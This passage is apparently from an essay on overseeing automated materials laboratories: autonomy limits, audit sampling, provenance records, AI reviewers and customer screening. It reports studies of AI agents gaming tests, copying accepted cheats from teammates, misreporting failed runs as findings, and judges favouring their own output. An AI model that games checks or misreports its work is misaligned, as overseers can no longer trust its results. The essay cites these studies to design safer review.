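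A clean record cannot replace such tests. *Safe-SDL* suggests giving a system more autonomy after it has completed enough operations without an incident, typically hundreds. But by the same arithmetic as for tokamak shots, 300 clean operations are consistent with an incident rate of almost 1 per cent. At that rate, a laboratory that runs 100 samples a day would average almost one incident a day. If those operations were all routine, they also provide little evidence of what happens when a planner proposes something unusual.

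### Whether tight limits prevent discovery

Researchers may object that a laboratory confined to known conditions will find only what people already expect. *Safe-SDL* concedes that fixed limits restrict the exploration these laboratories are built for. SynAgent's battery crystals, for example, needed at least 650 °C, so researchers would have missed the result completely under a cautious ceiling of 640 °C. Staff may also be tempted to switch off limits that block too much harmless work.

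The usual reply is that a system's freedom should depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. The benchmark by Sun and colleagues has four such tiers: carry on, verify first, stop and alert someone, or refuse. In an interview with the trade magazine GEN, the researcher Cong recommends letting agents handle routine work but instructing them to get human approval for any action missing from the protocol. Such an instruction is weaker than a limit in the equipment, because the model may misinterpret it or fail to follow it. A laboratory could put the principle into practice roughly as follows.

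| Action | Likely cost of a mistake | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat an X-ray measurement | An hour of instrument time | Software |
| Heat a tenth of a gram of a new mixture | A crucible | Software, within the operating limits |
| Make 100 grams of the same mixture | Possibly a fire | A person, after reviewing the small-scale result |
| Raise a pressure limit or bypass an interlock | Possibly an explosion | A safety engineer, never the planner |

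The weakness of this reply is that nobody knows in advance how much damage a truly new experiment could do. Heating a mixture can be reversed only until the mixture starts to react. Limiting the quantity partly solves this problem, because a tenth of a gram can release only a thousandth of the heat that 100 grams can. A laboratory can therefore allow a wide range of compositions and temperatures if it strictly limits amounts, and it will lose few discoveries, since most materials can be identified from a small sample. Some substances are dangerous even in tiny amounts, so the laboratory has to exclude them by name, along with mixtures known to produce them.

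Limits can also widen as evidence accumulates. *Safe-SDL* proposes research into systems that adjust their own limits, keeping larger margins where they have less data. This could recover some of the lost discoveries, but the model that was wrong about the hidden reaction in the example above could also get the safe margin wrong. Until somebody has tested such systems by deliberately introducing faults, it seems wiser to have a person approve any wider limit the software proposes.

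## Approving and auditing work done faster than people can read it

Tokamak teams can review each shot while the machine cools, but an automated materials laboratory has no such pause. Berkeley Lab put the A-Lab's output in 2023 at up to 200 samples a day. If an expert spent 15 minutes on each, one day's results would take 50 hours to review. If the lab ran at that rate seven days a week, it would need about nine full-time reviewers.

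At the A-Lab's long-run average of six or seven samples a day, the same review would take less than two hours. Staff at a slow laboratory can therefore keep reading everything, but those at a fast one can't and have to approve whole campaigns instead of individual experiments.

### What a campaign approval should fix

Reviewers who approve a campaign agree to a set of experiments that nobody has designed yet. They can do this responsibly only if the approval document clearly defines which experiments it covers. The table shows what such a document might contain for a search like Berkeley's for lithium chloride conductors. The figures for quantity, budget and stopping are invented.

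| Part | What the approval settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The property, how the laboratory measures it and how the planner scores it | A spinel that conducts lithium ions well; the scoring rule attached in full |
| Materials | Every permitted ingredient, and any forbidden combination | 21 named metal chlorides and nothing else |
| Limits | Temperatures, quantities and equipment | At most half a gram per sample |
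| Budget | Samples, days and total material | 400 samples or 60 days, whichever comes first |
| Stopping rule | What ends the campaign early, and who decides | A person reviews progress every 100 samples; work stops if repeated recipes disagree |
| Changes | What needs fresh approval | A new ingredient, a higher limit, a new scoring rule or a new version of the planner's model |

The budget limits risk as well as spending. A thousand samples of a tenth of a gram add up to 100 grams, so a campaign can keep every sample small and still make more of a substance than anyone would have approved in one batch. The list of changes is probably the easiest part to neglect. If a planner adds one unfamiliar ingredient a week, each change is small, but after three months the campaign may be very different from the one reviewers approved.

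Approving hundreds of experiments at once gives software much more freedom than most organisations allow it. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a study of AI agents in commercial use, most of which ran for a handful of steps before a person intervened. Their roadmap recommends giving software more autonomy only as auditable evidence of its reliability accumulates. A laboratory could follow this advice by approving the first 50 samples and auditing them before deciding whether to approve the next 200.

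### Every step, by risk, or afterwards

A campaign approval leaves open how closely people watch the individual experiments. There are three basic arrangements, and they differ greatly in cost.

| Arrangement | Expert time at 200 samples a day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every experiment | 50 hours | Reviewers start waving experiments through, and furnaces stand idle overnight |
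| A person approves the riskier ones, say 5 per cent | 2.5 hours | The sorting rules may put a dangerous experiment in the safe group |
| A person reviews a random ten results afterwards | 2.5 hours | The damage, if any, has already happened |

If one reviewer has to approve every step, 200 requests in an eight-hour day leave less than two and a half minutes for each. Nearly all the requests will be fine, and people who see a long run of good suggestions tend to stop checking them. Dratsch and colleagues measured this over-trust in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to grade mammograms alongside suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right grade about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong.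 For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from about 82 to 46 per cent.

Expertise therefore reduced the problem but did not remove it. The size of the effect could be quite different in a laboratory, where reviewers read diffraction patterns rather than mammograms. An easy precaution is for reviewers to write down their own reading of the data before seeing the software's.

Approval by risk saves reviewers' attention for the cases that need it. Its quality depends on the sorting rules, which people should write and the planner should not be able to change. It can also take more of reviewers' time than expected. In a search for new materials, most mixtures are untried, so a rule that refers every untried mixture to a person would refer most of them. If 40 per cent of 200 experiments needed a decision, reviewers would be back to 20 hours of work a day. The first week of a campaign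 will show whether the rules are workable.

Reviewing work afterwards is suitable only where the laboratory can tolerate a mistake. Most fast laboratories will therefore need a person's approval before doing anything irreversible or outside the familiar range, and a check afterwards on a sample of the rest.

### How much a random sample can prove

If a share p of results is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen results are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for successive tokamak shots. With an error rate of 5 per cent, 60 results would all be correct less than 5 per cent of the time. An auditor who checks 60 and finds no errors can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 5 per cent. Dividing three by the number of results checked gives nearly the same limit.

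| Results checked, all correct | Error rate is probably below | Expert time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.5 hours |
| 30 | 10% | 7.5 hours |
| 60 | 5% | 15 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 75 hours |

The size of the campaign hardly matters, so 60 checks are as informative about 20,000 results as about 2,000. This makes it practical to audit large campaigns. But the last row requires many checks, and finding even one error among the 60 raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 8 per cent.

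The A-Lab's 2023 claims provide a realistic test of random checks. When the team rechecked 40 reported successes by hand, four were inconclusive. A random check of five would have had a 43 per cent chance of including at least one of those four, and a check of ten about a 70 per cent chance. To reach 95 per cent, an auditor would have had to check 21, more than half the list. Reading all 40 would have taken ten hours. Sampling is a poor choice for a list that short, especially when the list is a paper's main result. It works better for routine results that nobody intends to publish but the planner will learn from.

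These figures assume that the auditor recognises every fault they look at. The outside chemists who criticised the A-Lab found errors in 35 of the 36 samples that the Berkeley team had classed as full successes. By their standard, checking almost any one of those samples would have revealed an error, yet the paper had passed peer review. If an auditor notices only half of the faults, the chance of catching at least one of the four in a check of ten falls from 70 to 42 per cent. Sixty apparently clean results would then show only that the error rate is below about 10 per cent.

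A laboratory can measure how often auditors miss errors by adding known bad results to the audit, such as a diffraction pattern whose analysis missed an impurity or a conductivity value caused by a short circuit. Auditors will probably also read more carefully if they know that some bad results have been planted.

Faults can also affect several samples at once. Each furnace in Berkeley's lithium chloride campaign held six samples, and a faulty thermometer would have affected all six. For such faults, checking 60 samples from ten furnace loads is little better than making ten independent checks, and finding ten clean loads is compatible with faults in up to 26 per cent of loads. Checking one sample from each of 60 loads avoids this problem and takes no more of the auditor's time.

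Random checks can also be slow to find errors. Suppose 1 per cent of results are wrong and an auditor checks ten a day. On average, the auditor would take more than ten days to find the first error, by which time the laboratory would have made about 2,000 samples and the planner would have learned from 20 wrong results. Auditors should therefore add some targeted checks, particularly of record-breaking results, since these steer the search and can be caused by measurement errors. They should exclude the targeted checks when estimating the overall error rate, because including them would make it look too high.

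### What a provenance record must hold

An auditor who finds a bad result has to work out where it came from and what else it affected. A provenance record makes this possible by linking each result to the data, models, instructions, tool calls and human approvals behind it. Many AI systems log their prompts and answers, but *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) points out that these logs are usually separate from the rest of the workflow, so someone reading them cannot tell which measurement a prompt drew on or what the machines did with the answer.

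PROV-AGENT extends PROV, an established web standard for describing data, activities and whoever is responsible for them. PROV-AGENT treats an AI agent as one of the responsible parties. Each campaign contains tasks, and each task uses some data and produces more. When an agent uses a tool, the record links that action to the language model call that informed it, and links the call to the exact prompt, the response, and the model's name, provider and settings. The links form a graph that an auditor can follow in either direction.

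People can trace the record backwards from a decision to the inputs that led to it, or forwards to what the decision affected. Tracing forwards is more useful after an error. In Berkeley's campaign, people had to correct 13 conductivity values. A forward search from those values would list every prompt that contained one of them, every recipe the agents wrote in response and every sample the laboratory made from those recipes. The team could then decide which experiments to repeat.

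Souza and colleagues tried their system on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several settings, a scoring routine rates them, and an agent built on GPT-4o picks one. Each choice influences the next, so a mistake can spread through an object with thousands of layers. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. The test showed that the software can store and retrieve the connections, but it did not measure how often an investigator would find the cause of a real fault. The first version recorded only an identifier and a name for each agent, and a laboratory would also want the version of the agent's code and tools.

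Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the physical side. They list the minimum that a laboratory should store about every event, in six groups.

| Group | Examples | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Numbers for the run, the event and the events that led to it | What caused this action |
| Observation | Images and readings, with units, calibration version and a flag for old or missing data | What information the planner had |
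| Action | The operation and its settings | What the planner requested |
| Execution | The device's acknowledgement, its completion signal and the raw data it sent | What the machine did |
| Safety | The rule applied, the remaining margin, the decision and any override by an operator | Why the system allowed or blocked the action |
| Environment | Software version, configuration, random seed and differences between clocks | Whether someone could replay the run |

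These fields let an auditor distinguish between a bad proposal, a good proposal that the safety software blocked, and a broken pump, which a simple list of errors would mix together. Laboratory instruments' clocks rarely agree. If a heater's clock runs 40 seconds behind a valve's, the heating may appear to have started before the solvent arrived when it actually started afterwards. Zhang and colleagues therefore store both the device's time and a common laboratory time, and record which event led to which.

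Two of their rules would be useful in any laboratory. First, the software must store the proposal and the safety decision before it sends a command to a device, so there should be no unrecorded actions. Second, an auditor can replay a run by repeating only the software checks, by sending the actions to a simulation, or by running the real equipment, which requires a person's approval and a list of permitted operations. Most of this is still a design, and the researchers acknowledge that someone with administrator rights could alter the basic log they have built. An auditor should ask who has those rights and whether a copy exists that those people cannot change.

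Neither design covers human decisions in much detail. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues include approvals in the record of a run, along with the plan, the tool calls, the versions of data and models, and the results of any evaluation. They add that instruments increasingly filter data before storing it, and that the record should then include what was discarded and why. For a laboratory that works under campaign approvals, the most useful link may be a simple one from each experiment to the version of the approval that permitted it.

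### The shortage of reviewers outside the laboratory

Journals and other scientists have less and less capacity to catch what a laboratory's own auditors miss. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, the server where many physicists and computer scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its notice, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv described the cap as a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, despite the cap.

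Moderators at arXiv screen papers but do not referee them, so these figures measure the pressure on peer review only indirectly. But many of the same papers go on to journals, whose referees are mostly unpaid. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues note that invented citations have already turned up in papers accepted at leading venues. Citations are much easier to check than a diffraction pattern. An automated laboratory that splits one campaign into 30 short papers passes the 50 hours of work a day on to people outside the laboratory.

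### The case for AI reviewers

If software produces results faster than people can read them, software could read them too. The evidence for this approach is better than many scientists would expect. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes a Harvard working paper that compared reviews of unpublished papers by AI models and by well-paid human experts. Former journal editors, who did not know which reviews were which, preferred the AI's in the large majority of cases. An AI judge also preferred the AI's reviews, though its preference deserves less weight.

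Editors' preferences show that the reviews were useful to read, but not how many faults the reviewers missed, which an auditor needs to know. A referee also works from a finished manuscript, and the decisive evidence of a bad result may be in the raw data or the powder. Still, an AI reviewer can read all 200 results every day without boredom, and no arrangement of human reviewers comes close to that.

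The main worry is that models judge their own work poorly. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its staff's work and graded the output by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of employees. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that preference would, as a reviewer, tend to approve the results that most need checking.

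*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error from an earlier round of the same tests. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their word allowance too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about the models. A similar error in a materials laboratory would be to report the effect of a blocked nozzle as a new property of the liquid.

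Better models may not solve this on their own. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) covers a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more. The bias may be smaller between different models from one family. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that model judges favoured stories from their own family only slightly. But judging a story is a matter of taste, and a shared blind spot in chemistry could be more serious. Two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of faults will together miss only 1 per cent if their misses are independent, but still 10 per cent if they miss the same faults.

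### Cheating that spreads between agents

A bad method may spread even when a reviewer makes the right decision. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete properly. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

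When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In one of the experiments, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the shared record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. This was probably because the rejected code showed how to pass the faulty test, which every honest solution failed.

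Timing also made a large difference. When an honest agent posted a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20 per cent of agents cheated. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 per cent cheated despite the same warning. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so copying remained common.

These numbers may not apply directly to a laboratory, because all the tasks were programming problems, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating also did not always persist. In networks of 256 agents, it spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

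The same thing could happen in automated laboratories, though. Berkeley's agents wrote a short conclusion after each experiment, which was included in later prompts. If an automatic purity test passed a bad fit and the record marked the sample as a success, later agents would see both the method and its apparent approval. A laboratory could reduce this risk by keeping an audit archive separate from the planner's working memory. The archive would hold everything, including failures and rejected work. The working memory would include experiments honestly reported as failures, but leave out any analysis that a reviewer had rejected as improper. It is a reasonable guess that this would help, but Vaid has not tested whether removing rejected work stops the spread.

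Starting each campaign with new agents may also help. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and continued in the same conversation cheated on a second problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39 per cent.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

Reviewing can also fail without any cheating. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a limit on the average cost per patient. No program could meet both, so the result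 showed which goal the agents had put first. Each arrangement was run about 30 times per model.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two least capable. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A laboratory therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of its members or from the team's results on a different task.

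The transcripts suggest why. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the sepsis gap, but much less of the gap on the news task.

The most important finding for an overseer is that review did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried pairing each programmer with a reviewer, having the programmers review one another and having the manager review everyone, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems. The most effective approach combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole system and had the power to change any part of it. The study covers only Claude models and tasks with a deliberate conflict between safety and cost, so other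 teams may behave differently.

A materials laboratory could easily reproduce the weaker arrangement. One agent might check the recipe, another the furnace log and a third the diffraction fit. Each could be right about its own part while nobody checks whether the powder in the furnace was the one in the recipe. One reviewer should follow a few samples from the stock bottle to the reported result and have the authority to pause the campaign.

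### A workable division of labour

AI reviewers are most useful for deciding what people should read. Suppose an AI reviewer checks 200 results and flags 20. A person reads those 20 and a random ten of the other 180, which takes seven and a half hours. Most of the errors should be in the flagged results, and the random ten are used to estimate how many the AI reviewer misses. Without them, the laboratory could not tell whether a day with few flags had few errors or the AI reviewer had missed them.

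On this evidence, the reviewer should run on a model from a different developer than the planner's, work from the raw data rather than the planner's summary, and be tested with the same planted faults as the human auditors. For decisions with serious consequences, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend a check against a measurement that the agent does not control, because an agent can reason soundly from incorrect information about the world. If the planner and reviewer rely on the same miscalibrated thermometer, they will agree with each other and both be wrong.

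The laboratory also has to decide in advance what to do when the random ten include a fault that the AI reviewer passed. One such fault implies that there are others, so the laboratory has to do more than correct that result. The planner should stop proposing experiments until someone has searched the provenance record for work that relied on the result and checked more samples from the same furnace, instrument and week. If the campaign approval does not give a named person the power to order that pause, the robots will keep running experiments while the auditor looks for someone who can stop them.

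## Screening who may use the laboratory, and for what

A campaign approval limits what the machines may do, but it relies on somebody knowing who wants the results and why. In a university department, people learn this without trying. The supervisor knows why a student has ordered a toxic reagent, the storekeeper knows the student, and colleagues would notice if the order made no sense.

*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025), a paper on export controls, describes how customers usually use a cloud laboratory. A new user creates a profile with personal details, an affiliation and a means of payment, then plans the experiment in the provider's software. The user can send in samples or use the provider's stock, follow the data almost live, and often change the instructions partway through. The customer knows the purpose of the work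 and the staff know which materials they are handling, but perhaps nobody knows both.

Governments have known about this problem for years. The Australia Group is an informal body of 43 participants that coordinates export controls on items useful for chemical and biological weapons. At a closed meeting in Paris in 2019, its delegates were trying to decide what to do about robots that do the work of a person with a pipette. They were given plastic pipettes and asked to imagine using them, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Laboratories in the cloud* (2019).

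### Controls that already apply

Using a robot does not change which substances are illegal or need a licence. Four sets of rules matter most for chemistry, materials and fusion.

| Control | What it covers | Difficulty with a remote or automated laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Toxic chemicals and their precursors, except for permitted purposes such as medicine and research; three schedules list the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors may check | Inspections concentrate on industry, and legality depends on a purpose the laboratory may not know |
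| Explosives precursor rules, such as EU Regulation 2019/1148 | Sales of listed chemicals; suppliers must check business customers and report suspicious transactions | The supplier's customer is the laboratory, so the laboratory has to question its own customers |
| Australia Group lists, which the EU applies through its dual-use regulation | Exports of listed chemicals, equipment, software and technical information | It is often unclear whether a remote service counts as an export |
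| Nuclear Suppliers Group lists | Exports of nuclear items and of dual-use items, including tritium, lithium-6, beryllium and some superconducting magnets | Ordinary fusion research uses many of the same items |

Export controls are the hardest of these to apply. Brockmann and colleagues go through a cloud laboratory order step by step and find several points where a licence might be necessary. The simplest case is a listed chemical that crosses a border, either as a sample sent to the laboratory or as a product sent back. Instructions and results can also count as controlled technical information, although most results will be early-stage research and may fall under an exemption for basic science. Countries disagree about whether letting a foreign customer use controlled software on a server counts as exporting it. An automated service does not fit the usual definitions of technical assistance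 well, but a staff member who helps design the experiment might be providing it.

"Catch-all" controls extend the licence requirement to unlisted items if the exporter knows, or the authorities have warned, that the items may be meant for a weapons programme. This is the rule best suited to new materials, which are not on any list. But it depends on information, and a provider that doesn't question its customers will rarely have any. If something goes wrong, the laboratory's logs give investigators unusually complete evidence of what happened. They are less useful for proving intent, which many countries require for a criminal conviction.

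Fusion research already screens experiments in part, because the people who review proposals for tokamak time ask what each experiment is for. Access to software and materials is a more sensitive matter. Some simulation codes for laser fusion are restricted because they are also relevant to nuclear weapons. An AI agent that runs such a code should have no wider permissions than the person it works for, and the agent's answers may need the same protection as the code.

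### Dual-use policy written for biology

Most policy on dual-use research concerns pathogens and toxins. Even the official US definition of a cloud laboratory, which comes from a framework on DNA synthesis, refers to capabilities "across the life sciences". Ferreira da Silva and colleagues warn that biosecurity policy does not address the dual-use concerns raised by combining capable AI models with remotely accessible laboratories. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026) reports calls for rules specific to materials and chemistry, partly because people could misuse generative models to design toxic substances.

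The emphasis on biology leaves materials research without a routine review of purpose. It is understandable, because organisms multiply, whereas a laboratory that makes tenths of a gram of a chemical is poorly suited to producing weapons. But if a customer wants a planner to search for compounds that release energy faster, the purpose might be airbags, rocket propellant or a weapon. The safety committee will ask whether the laboratory can handle the samples. If the customer is in the same country and none of the ingredients is on a control list, no export officer will see the request, and the university's dual-use committee may consider only biology. The law still forbids making a weapon, but nobody is responsible for checking beforehand whether the customer intends to make one.

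### The model from gene synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order have faced a similar problem. *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), from the US engineering-biology consortium EBRC, traces their screening to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that introduced it in 2009, and to US government guidance issued in 2010. The guidance recommended that companies confirm that the customer is legitimate and compare the ordered sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins.

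A match during customer screening should lead to an inquiry. *What are the Components of an Effective Biosecurity Customer Screening Protocol?*, from Battelle, a US research organisation that works on screening, stresses that flagging a customer achieves little unless the company then resolves the concern or informs law enforcement. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues cite a proposal for cloud laboratories to adopt similar customer checks and form a similar security consortium.

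The customer check should transfer fairly easily, but the check on the order will not. A DNA order is a string of letters that describes the product completely, so software can compare it with other strings. A material has no equivalent, because its chemical formula leaves out the crystal structure, the particle size and the amount, all of which can affect how dangerous it is. Individual molecules are somewhat easier to check, because software can compare their structures with those of listed chemicals, but a similar structure does not guarantee a similar effect.

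Gene synthesis companies know what they are making before they start, so they can screen each order when it arrives. An automated laboratory may have no product to screen when a customer orders a search, because the planner chooses most of the samples later. The provider can screen the goal and the permitted ingredients before the search starts, then check each new sample as the planner proposes it.

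Even gene synthesis companies struggle to screen new designs. At a 2024 workshop described in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology* (2024), James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience said that screening already takes a lot of human effort and that companies have no shared way to estimate risk. He wanted screening to move from recognising known sequences towards predicting what a sequence does. For materials, that would mean predicting hazardous properties, which is an unsolved research problem for many compounds.

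### Screening the action as well as the substance

Another approach is to screen what the customer wants done. Identifying a toxic compound in a water sample serves the public, but a customer who wants to make that compound needs a very good reason. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) describes a system that screens the molecule and classifies the requested action separately. A control outside the language model decides whether the work may proceed.

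The researchers tested 22 language models on 100 compounds in risk groups and 200 others for comparison. They report that models that mentioned a compound's regulatory status when identifying it did not always withhold help with making or obtaining it in a separate task. This is a good reason not to leave screening to the planner.

Laboratories also need to check each request as a whole. For *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener*, Gault (2026) built a small hackathon prototype that converts a protocol into a map of its steps and applies rules to the complete workflow. The rules cover chemical hygiene, shipping and hazardous waste as well as biosecurity. The prototype is only a proof of concept, but a materials laboratory could use the same structure with different rules.

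### A procedure for screening

The proposals for cloud laboratories and the practice of gene synthesis companies suggest a procedure with five steps:

1. **Verify the customer.** The provider confirms who the person is, whom they work for and who else can use the account. If an AI agent places the orders, a verified person should stand behind it. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose three tiers of checks for users of biological design tools, modelled on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering.
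2. **Screen the request.** Software checks the ingredients, quantities, intended product and planned actions against the legal lists and the laboratory's own rules. It repeats the check whenever the customer or the planner changes something that matters.
3. **Refer doubtful cases to a person.** The reviewer needs to know the chemistry and have the authority to refuse a paying customer.
4. **Keep records.** The provenance record should include the customer's identity, the stated purpose, and the reviewer's decision with reasons.
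5. **Share alerts.** Providers tell one another about serious, confirmed concerns, and tell the authorities when the law or the danger requires it.

The third step will take the most judgement. For example, a request to measure how well a porous material absorbs a toxic gas could come from a company that makes gas masks, and the measurement itself has a protective use. A reviewer could look up the company's products, call it on a published phone number and ask whether a less toxic gas would work instead. A real manufacturer will probably have ready answers, and the laboratory may end up with a safer experiment. If the replies are vague, the reviewer can refuse the request without having to prove bad intent.

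Checks at registration are not enough, because an intruder might take over an honest customer's account or the laboratory's software. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* notes that an attacker could alter temperatures or concentrations to spoil years of research or damage equipment. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* recommends that nobody be able to alter the plans and code after a person has approved them. It also recommends that a supervisor have the power to stop any experiment, and that the authorities be told if an AI system tries to conceal or falsify what it is doing.

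### False alarms, secrets and honest customers

Nearly everyone who orders an experiment has an ordinary reason, so most alarms will be false. Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 requests a year, of which one is harmful, and its software flags 90 per cent of harmful requests and 2 per cent of harmless ones. Staff would have to investigate about 200 harmless requests a year, and only about one flag in 220 would be correct. If each investigation took an hour, the work would fill five working weeks for one person, which a commercial laboratory can probably spare. If the software flagged 20 per cent of harmless requests, the work would take about 2,000 hours, which is a full-time job. Reviewers may also grow careless after many false alarms, so the laboratory should submit a few invented harmful requests to check whether reviewers catch them.

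Customer checks also favour people with well-known employers. A university e-mail address is easy to confirm, but a two-person start-up or a scientist in a country with few research institutions may have to supply more documents and wait longer. Cloud laboratories could help these customers most. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* estimates that equipping a laboratory may cost $800,000, plus $80,000 a year for maintenance. A fair procedure would tell applicants what evidence to provide, set a deadline for the decision and let them appeal.

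Brockmann and colleagues doubt that identity and affiliation checks would stop everyone they are meant to stop. They think such checks would hinder an independent group more than a state, and that providers have few warning signs to look for beyond listed substances. Customer screening is therefore best seen as a way to deter and delay amateurs. Intelligence agencies and export authorities have to play a larger part in stopping states.

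Another objection is that screening could expose trade secrets. A company developing a battery does not want a provider's reviewers to know the target composition, let alone send it to rival laboratories in an alert. Providers can reduce this problem by using confidentiality agreements and restricting who sees a request. A shared alert could identify the customer and the type of concern but omit the recipe. A mistaken alert could shut an innocent scientist out of every laboratory at once, so a person should confirm each alert before it is sent, and the scientist should have a way to get errors corrected.

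### How much skill and equipment automation replaces

The case for strict screening depends on how much a remote laboratory would help someone with bad intentions. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) explains that society has long relied on two obstacles to misuse, which are the years of practice needed to acquire hands-on skill and the difficulty of obtaining monitored ingredients. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the overall chemical and biological risk. Some experts it cites think novices would still struggle to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. The concern is reasonable because a cloud laboratory could supply the equipment and some of the procedure, though it would not necessarily supply regulated materials without checks.

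*No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a biology researcher, counts only a handful of commercial cloud laboratories: Emerald Cloud Lab, Strateos and Ginkgo. A 2025 RAND study found 15 organisations worldwide, but the post says most of these do not serve outside customers. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Each provider has its own software, and a new customer needs long discussions with staff to get a protocol working. Those discussions are an informal security check, because the staff ask what the experiment is for.

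Brockmann and colleagues add that customers still need laboratory experience to set sensible objectives and foresee failures, and that nobody can watch a remote experiment as closely as one in the same room. They consider it highly unlikely that anyone could produce chemical weapons on a military scale in a cloud laboratory without being detected. Misuse is more plausible earlier, during development and testing.

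These arguments were sound at the time, but some of the obstacles are weakening. Unfamiliar software is among the first barriers that language models remove. Coscientist could already write a cloud laboratory's scripts in 2023, and the visitors who tried Ginkgo's machines in February 2026 needed only plain language. As providers make ordering easier, they also remove the conversations in which someone used to ask what the work was for. A provider that automates its sales should replace those conversations with a deliberate check.

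### What cloud laboratories do today

Some cloud laboratories already do this screening. At the 2024 workshop, Emerald's co-founder D. J. Kleinbaum said that the company vets both users and experiments for feasibility, safety and biosecurity. Emerald also took part in the Coscientist research, whose dual-use study concluded that fully monitored cloud laboratories are safer than machines merely connected to the internet. Emerald's involvement means the assessment was not neutral, but the reasoning is plausible because a commercial provider has staff, logs and a reputation to lose. Neither Kleinbaum's statement nor the study shows how often the checks work. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many requests a company referred to a person, how many it refused and how many planted test requests it caught.

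In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues described screening at the point where a digital design becomes a physical experiment as "largely voluntary". The licensing and export rules are compulsory, but in general no law requires a materials laboratory to verify every customer, review the purpose of a request or warn other providers. Customer screening does not cover company laboratories with no outside customers, such as the one Google DeepMind is planning. These laboratories would need an internal reviewer to ask employees and research partners the same questions.

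A materials laboratory that screens voluntarily could also lose business to one that doesn't. At the workshop, the biotechnology analyst Rob Carlson said that the guidelines on DNA synthesis had led to a new tier of providers, mostly outside the United States, that catered to customers who wanted to avoid the guidelines. Common rules across countries would be the best remedy, but they will take years to negotiate.

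Public funders can act sooner. The US National Science Foundation is paying for a network of programmable cloud laboratories, which will share standards for data and AI. The foundation could require every laboratory in the network to use the same customer checks, accept one another's verified users and publish the number of requests they refuse. Researchers would then need to prove their identity only once, and the network could find out what screening costs before governments decide whether to require it elsewhere.

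## Deciding who is answerable

Even a well-run laboratory will sometimes fail, and somebody has to pay for the damage, correct the paper or explain to an inspector what happened. In *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, Tobias and Wahab point out that no legal system holds a machine liable, so liability stays with the people who built or used it. They see the threat of damages as a form of governance. They also worry that organisations will blame accidents on "AI or machine failure", making it harder for injured people to get compensation.

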